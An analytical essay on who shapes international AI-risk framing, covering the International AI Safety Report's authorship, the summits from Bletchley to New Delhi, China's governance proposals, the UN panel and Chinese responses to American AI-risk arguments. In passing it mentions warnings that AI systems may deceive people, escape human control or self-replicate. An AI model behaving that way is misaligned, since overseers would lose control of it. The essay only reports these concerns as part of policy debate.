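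Bertin Martens of Bruegel, an economics institute in Brussels, asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether Europe should catch up with the United States or "prosper below the tech frontier". In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), he saw DeepSeek's low costs as an opening for European developers with small budgets. Research on skills gives some support to staying below the frontier. Pal, Schneider and Nurski (2025), of the Berlin think tank interface, found that Europe has more people who can apply basic AI methods than it has jobs for them, but fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced engineering vacancy. Negele and colleagues cite this shortage as an obstacle to reaching the frontier, but it could equally be a reason to concentrate on using AI well.

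Settling for second place, like India's late-mover strategy, works best for Europe if AI does not end up doing most AI research. If it does, the leaders could quickly get much further ahead and decide who gets access to their systems, and Europe would regret its choice.

Sovereignty by itself also does nothing to prevent loss of control, because European developers could lose control of a model just as American ones could. Public funding for computing could support both sovereignty and safety if it came with safety research. In the Diplomacy scenario, the Commission reserves 35% of the capacity of its new computing centres for safety research.

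## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report: who defines the risks

CFG's scenario writers took their outside advisers mostly from American and British institutions, and the essay in *PLA Daily* relied almost entirely on foreign authorities. Such borrowing is weak evidence that an Anglo-American framing dominates the international debate on AI risk, because people also borrow arguments they find convincing. Better evidence would be who writes and pays for the international texts, which languages and sources they use, and whose worries come first. The claim is strong if American and British institutions lead on all these points and other governments accept the result. It is weaker if other countries can change the agenda, or if the American and British governments don't support the framing themselves.

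In 2024 a UN advisory body found that the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge, collects studies of how different cultures picture intelligent machines, partly to counter the influence of English-language films, novels and technology companies, though the book was itself published in English, by Oxford University Press. The International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments asked for, is a better test of who decides what governments should fear, because membership lists and popular stories don't show this.

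### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's 2023 AI summit wanted a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The British Crown owns the copyright. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal.

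The contributor list names 33 lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and members of the writing group. Counting each person once, by the country where the listed institution is mainly based, and leaving out the chair and the advisers, gives this result:

| Country of institution | Writers |
|---|---|
| Britain | 12 |
| United States | 11 |
| European Union | 5 |
| Canada | 2 |
| China | 1 |
| India | 0 |
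| Independent | 2 |

American and British institutions therefore employ 23 of the 33 writers, or 70%. A few small research groups are hard to assign to a country, but reclassifying one or two would change that share little. The only writer at a Chinese institution is Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI. The 24 senior advisers are somewhat more varied. At least 13 work in the United States or Britain, but two are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one is in Brazil and one is in Chile.

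The count shows where people work, which is only a rough guide to what they think. A team drawn from American universities can disagree about AI more than a team drawn from thirty governments. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan. Together they wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known American case against the superintelligence story.

The choice of company reviewers is harder to defend. The 18 companies that commented include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. None of the leading Chinese developers are among them, although one section covers open-weight models and Chinese companies make the best ones.

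Governments influence the Safety Report mainly through an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues say its nominees come from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which means 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UK government's membership notice of July 2025, titled *International AI Safety Report*, lists Zeng Yi as China's nominee and Balaraman Ravindran as India's. Zeng wants to delay superintelligence, and Ravindran chaired the committee that gave India its principle of "innovation over restraint", so they are unlikely to want the same report.

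Neither of them could have blocked a sentence, because the panel gives technical advice and the writers have full discretion over the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries line by line. The Safety Report's arrangement protects it from diplomats who would weaken it, but it also makes the choice of writers more important, since a country missing from the writing team can't seek changes at an approval stage.

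The July 2025 notice still named a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list, the only country to drop out. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to support the final version, and they gave no public reason. China, India and the EU stayed on. The American refusal is hard to reconcile with the view that the Safety Report is an instrument of Anglo-American dominance.

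### Which risks the Safety Report covers

Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The risk chapter has eight sections: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. The section on loss of control is slightly longer than any other, at about eight of 51 pages. Deliberate misuse takes up about half the chapter. Most of these subjects also appear in China's safety framework, and few officials in Delhi or Brussels would dismiss any of them as imaginary.

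The 2026 report's omissions are more revealing. Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that they no longer cover bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which were all in the 2025 edition. Bias and privacy are central to European law and to much Indian criticism of AI. The 2026 edition also drops the separate sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. It has no section on the danger of losing access to foreign chips and models, which may be a country's main worry. It also has no section on threats to a government's political or ideological security, which the Chinese minister Chen Yixin put at the top of his list, though the section on manipulation covers some of the same techniques.

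India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword titled "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He writes that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls for fair access to computing power and data. The report's table of contents includes little on these topics.

There are sensible reasons for the narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues think careful analysis helps most at the frontier, where evidence is most uncertain, and a new UN panel is supposed to cover the broader concerns. A report on everything would also be less useful to a busy official. But this division means that only one group of risks is labelled "safety", and a minister who reads only the Safety Report could conclude that discrimination is another department's responsibility.

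Any writing team, including an all-Indian one, would have found it hard to avoid American evidence, because the companies with the most capable models are American. The International AI Safety Report's evidence on AI-assisted hacking comes partly from AI companies' security analyses, and its evidence on AI help with biological weapons comes partly from tests that companies ran before releasing a model.

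Xu (2026), in the *China Daily* article *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, noted that the Safety Report discussed the second version of China's safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, and that it put China's share of notable new models in 2024 at 24.2%. Xu presented the Safety Report as joint work that included China and did not complain about a foreign agenda. *China Daily* had earlier published Dong Ting's argument that countries compete to define AI risk, so Chinese state media have no settled view of such projects.

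### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Safety Report grew out of a series of summits whose official theme changed from safety to action and then to impact.

| Summit | Stated theme | Who signed the main statement | Extreme risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain, China and India | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
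| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that help to make weapons or evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the US and Britain | Safety is one aim among several |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, Britain, China and India | None |

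*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which China and India both signed, comes closest to the Anglo-American account. It singles out the risks of frontier models, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions problems of control, but does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It also says that bias, privacy and human rights need urgent attention and that poorer countries need help with AI, though the signatories' joint programme of work is about frontier risk.

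In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made voluntary safety commitments, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes both early summits as reaching broad agreement to address AI risks without binding rules.

The countries split at the Paris summit. The French hosts wanted AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports, but the United States refused to sign the declaration. Vice President Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). Britain also refused, but its government later gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text avoided hard questions about national security and offered too little practical clarity on global governance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a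 "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. So the two countries the framing is named after rejected a declaration that China and India accepted, and a leading American advocate of the framing was also disappointed.

The New Delhi declaration, reproduced in full in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". The signatories want affordable access to AI, open-source applications where appropriate, training, energy efficiency and help for scientists in countries that lack computing power. They promise to respect national sovereignty. They welcome voluntary, industry-led security measures, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. They don't mention human rights, although the EU endorsed the text. They also don't mention the International AI Safety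 Report, which Britain's minister had looked forward to showing at the summit.

The Indian government shaped the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that, besides the declaration, organisations committed to developing tests of AI in under-represented languages. Language is a central concern of Indian policy, and no earlier summit had put it near the top of its agenda. Many participants, Fortune (2026) reports, had hoped for a way for middle powers to keep AI's benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies, but the summit produced a non-binding text.

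Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories tripled and the warnings disappeared from the declaration. The admission of the global South is only one possible explanation, because the American government also changed in January 2025 and the new administration was unlikely to sign the Bletchley wording. Lawfare finds that the G7, which has no members from the global South, has also scaled back its language on safety in favour of prosperity. New Delhi therefore shows that India can set a summit's agenda when Washington likes the result, but not what would happen if Washington objected.

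### China's proposals and the UN panel

China has proposed institutions of its own. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists its safety measures, including shared testing platforms, emergency response, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, and more research on how models work. The plan supports a leading role for the UN. Concordia AI found it unclear who would carry out the plan, because the conference issued it rather than the central government.

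The Chinese plan has more on testing and emergencies than the New Delhi declaration does. This suggests that Beijing doesn't see AI safety as a foreign imposition, since it could have left the subject out of its own plan.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, name Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan among the founders and note that no major Western democracy joined. The organisation is based in Shanghai and will focus on training and infrastructure for developing countries. Graylin thinks China means it as a rival to Western institutions, but that its practical work closely matches the UN's aims. Graylin therefore recommends that Western governments take part instead of boycotting it.

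Few of the Chinese organisation's founders seem to have chosen sides. Brazil and Indonesia also nominate members of the Safety Report's panel. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, and in July it joined the Chinese organisation. Governments like these may care less about choosing between an American and a Chinese account of AI's future than about who offers chips and training.

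The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most representative of the new bodies. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists only two members as American and one as British, along with two from China, one from India and several from Africa. But eight members work mainly at American or British universities, and four more work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. These 12 make up 30% of the panel, which is still far below the Safety Report's 70%, but the share depends heavily on whether members are counted by nationality or by employer. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may bring knowledge of Senegal to the panel, but her laboratory, funding and colleagues are American.

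Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include at least three other people connected with the Safety Report: Ravindran, the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir and the German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf. The panel's first report, published in July 2026, covers human rights, culture, the environment and child safety, which fills some of the gaps in the Safety Report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's central argument as a warning that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The Safety Report had already described this problem as the "evidence dilemma". Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised saw the two reports as a sign of growing agreement on AI's risks, but the reports are not fully independent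 because they share a chair and some members.

The warning also conflicts with India's guidelines, in which Ravindran's committee asked for empirical evidence of harm before regulation, so an Indian official could now cite Ravindran in support of either position.

In July 2026, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the more than 1,500 written comments submitted beforehand, only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Part of the disagreement is therefore between governments, which want growth, and the scientists and campaigners who advise or criticise them. This complicates the idea that the West presses a safety agenda on everyone else.

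### "AI 2027" without the race

The American scenario *AI 2027* reached China less than a day after publication. Between 4 and 7 April 2025, at least nine Chinese articles, videos and online discussions covered it. The most prominently placed article appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and in *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet that works within the state's rules. Its headline announced a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world and people become background characters in a video game.

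The article's timeline ran from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to December 2027, when people have only months left to decide their own future. It dropped every reference to China, including the fictional Chinese company and its theft of an American model. Three of the other eight items also left out the rivalry between the US and China. One was a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and a co-author, which a video channel cut off before the part on racing with China. The remaining five mentioned the race, though often briefly or in disguise. One blogger called China "East Big", and another retold the whole plot, labeled as science fiction, for an audience of about two dozen.

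Outsiders can't tell whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts. The original website stayed open to readers in China, which suggests that the censors weren't very worried. Writers may have avoided anything that could make them lose an account. The cuts left in the warning that machines might end human control within three years, but removed the suggestion that China might take part in the race that led to it.

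Cutting the Chinese rival close behind changes the scenario's argument as well as its politics. The disaster now looks like a purely technical failure, and readers miss the main political warning, that fear of a rival leads people to ignore danger signs.

Some people read the English original. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views. Many participants objected to China's role as the villain, some called the scenario half science fiction, and others suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record of accurate forecasts. The American story spread quickly, but editors removed half of it and readers disputed it. The nine items come from only four days, which is a small sample, and most had very few readers.

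Scholars import American work more openly. In March 2026, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a Chinese version of a RAND report on AGI strategy. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduced it as a new contribution to a deadlocked debate. The editors were most struck by a passage that presents China as a partner, in which RAND claims that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a future where they lose the power to determine their own affairs.

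### How the Global Times answered Anthropic

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. He wrote that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

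The *Global Times* called the proposed remedy a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance. It did not dismiss the danger, and argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. Two days before Amodei's essay, a Chinese news site had carried a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The part that Cowhig translated relays their warning without mockery.

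*People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, carried a longer *Global Times* article on its website under the title *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In it, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while wanting to hold China back.

The two aims can be compatible from an American point of view. If China does not join a slowdown, a country that is twelve months ahead can pause for almost a year before losing its lead, so someone who fears a Chinese lead will want a wider gap before slowing down. To Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to fall further behind before negotiating. Xiang is therefore right about the diplomacy, even though Amodei's position is logically consistent.

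The article's other experts explained Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product might decide the fate of civilisation can expect a higher valuation, but added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The *Global Times* also cited the BBC, *The Atlantic* and an American investor in support. In July it had built an editorial, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), around a *New York Times* analogy in which Americans treat AI like a nuclear weapon and the Chinese treat it like nuclear power. The paper gets much of its material from the American and British press, even when it attacks the American account.

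China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic's CEO of "fearmongering" about Chinese AI development. On the same day, President Trump called demands for a slowdown in AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Each government expected the other country to gain from a slowdown.

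### Whether the shared worry is an imported one

People who dispute the dominance claim point out that Chinese scientists helped to write the warnings. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had co-written the 2024 article in *Science*, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025 with Hinton, Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They cited growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape control, and called for red lines that can be verified worldwide. That week Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. The Chinese government had its own adviser say this on the main stage of its own conference, which suggests that the warning was not just meant to please foreigners.

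These scientists attend the same meetings and read the same papers as their Western colleagues, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Some people have arrived at the worry through their own work, which is a better sign. Thorbecke cites a paper, co-written by DeepSeek's founder, that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy". The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 leading models for signs of deception, self-replication and other dangerous abilities. Its framework resembles those of Western companies, but the test results don't depend on where the idea came from.

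Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, reached part of the Anglo-American account through his own work. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has to use weaker versions, and he named Anthropic as the company he least wanted in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear that too few people will control AI, but they would spread the technology among democracies, while Liu wants it to be cheap and open to everyone.

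The evidence from Chinese companies also limits this reply. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Most laboratories treated safety as obeying the rules, and regulators mainly used the term to mean control of information. He expects proposals about hackers and biological weapons to do better in Beijing than proposals about loss of control. In the same collection, however, Triolo recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The Party's theoretical journal printed its warning about human survival four months later. Shared concern seems to be strongest among senior scientists, growing among officials and weakest in the companies that build the models.

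The other main reply is that the American government itself rejects much of the agenda. It refused to sign in Paris, left the Safety Report's panel, and signed in New Delhi only after the warnings had been dropped. Britain still funds the Safety Report, but within days of the Paris summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Anglo-American" is therefore a fair description of the experts who developed this account of AI risk and still write much of the international literature on it, but a poor one of what the American government wants. The claim of dominance holds for authorship, funding and evidence, but largely fails for what governments have agreed to since 2025.

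Access to evidence may be the most lasting advantage. The US and British governments' institutes have tested leading American models before release, while an Indian or Kenyan institute that wants to check the results usually has to wait for the public version or trust the published findings. Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone with enough chips can examine the best Chinese ones, which are only some months behind the leading American models, and evaluators in Delhi or Nairobi could test them for the risks they care about without asking permission.
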